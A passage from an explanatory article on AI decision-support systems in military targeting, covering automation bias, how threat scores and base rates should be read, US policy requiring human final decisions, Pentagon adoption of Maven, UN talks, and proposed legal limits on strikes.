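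However, greater trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. But a detailed explanation could also make a wrong target more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding sometimes increased misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. The most effective designs made people check the output for themselves.

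To avoid double counting, a commander needs to know which evidence the score used. A display could show, for example, that a score came only from radar speed and course. She also needs to know the system's error rates and roughly how common threats are at that moment. With the error rates in the example, a flag means a 4 percent chance that the track is hostile if 1 in 100 tracks is hostile, and an 82 percent chance if half of them are, so the same flag should alarm her much less on a quiet day than during a raid.

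Apparently nobody has tested whether a list of inputs stops people from counting evidence twice. The chest radiologists presumably knew that the AI had read the same X-ray, yet they treated its prediction as independent. People given a list may also need practice on cases where the score adds nothing.

### American policy and the UN talks

American policy relies on a human making the final decision. According to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, AI assists people but has no authority over high-stakes choices such as using lethal force. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco).

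The Pentagon is trying to spread these systems quickly. In January 2026, a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department's AI office authority to open up the data the systems need. In March his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget. He wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be the cornerstone of the department's command-and-control strategy.

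According to Kahn and colleagues, the 2023 Political Declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, says that states should train personnel to understand the limits of military AI systems and reduce the risk of automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias".

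The UN talks are about autonomous weapons, so their rules may not cover software that only recommends a target to a person. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo urge regulators to address the neglected risks of decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons.

Requiring a human decision doesn't address anchoring, since the score may distort that decision. Measures against automation bias would help only in part, because the commander who reached 69 percent had no evidence against the flag. Even if she had been trained to look for contradictions between the radar and the software, she would have found none.

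Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another legal scholar, propose rules that would limit strikes directly. They worry that decision-support systems can find lawful targets much faster than people can, perhaps 50 a day where analysts once found 100 a year, so that armies attack many they would once have left alone. The law could presume a strike illegal if it relied on such a system and would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. A fixed limit would not depend on how dangerous the commander thought the target was, so a misleading threat score couldn't raise it. But applying the limit would require an estimate of civilian harm, which may also come from a machine.
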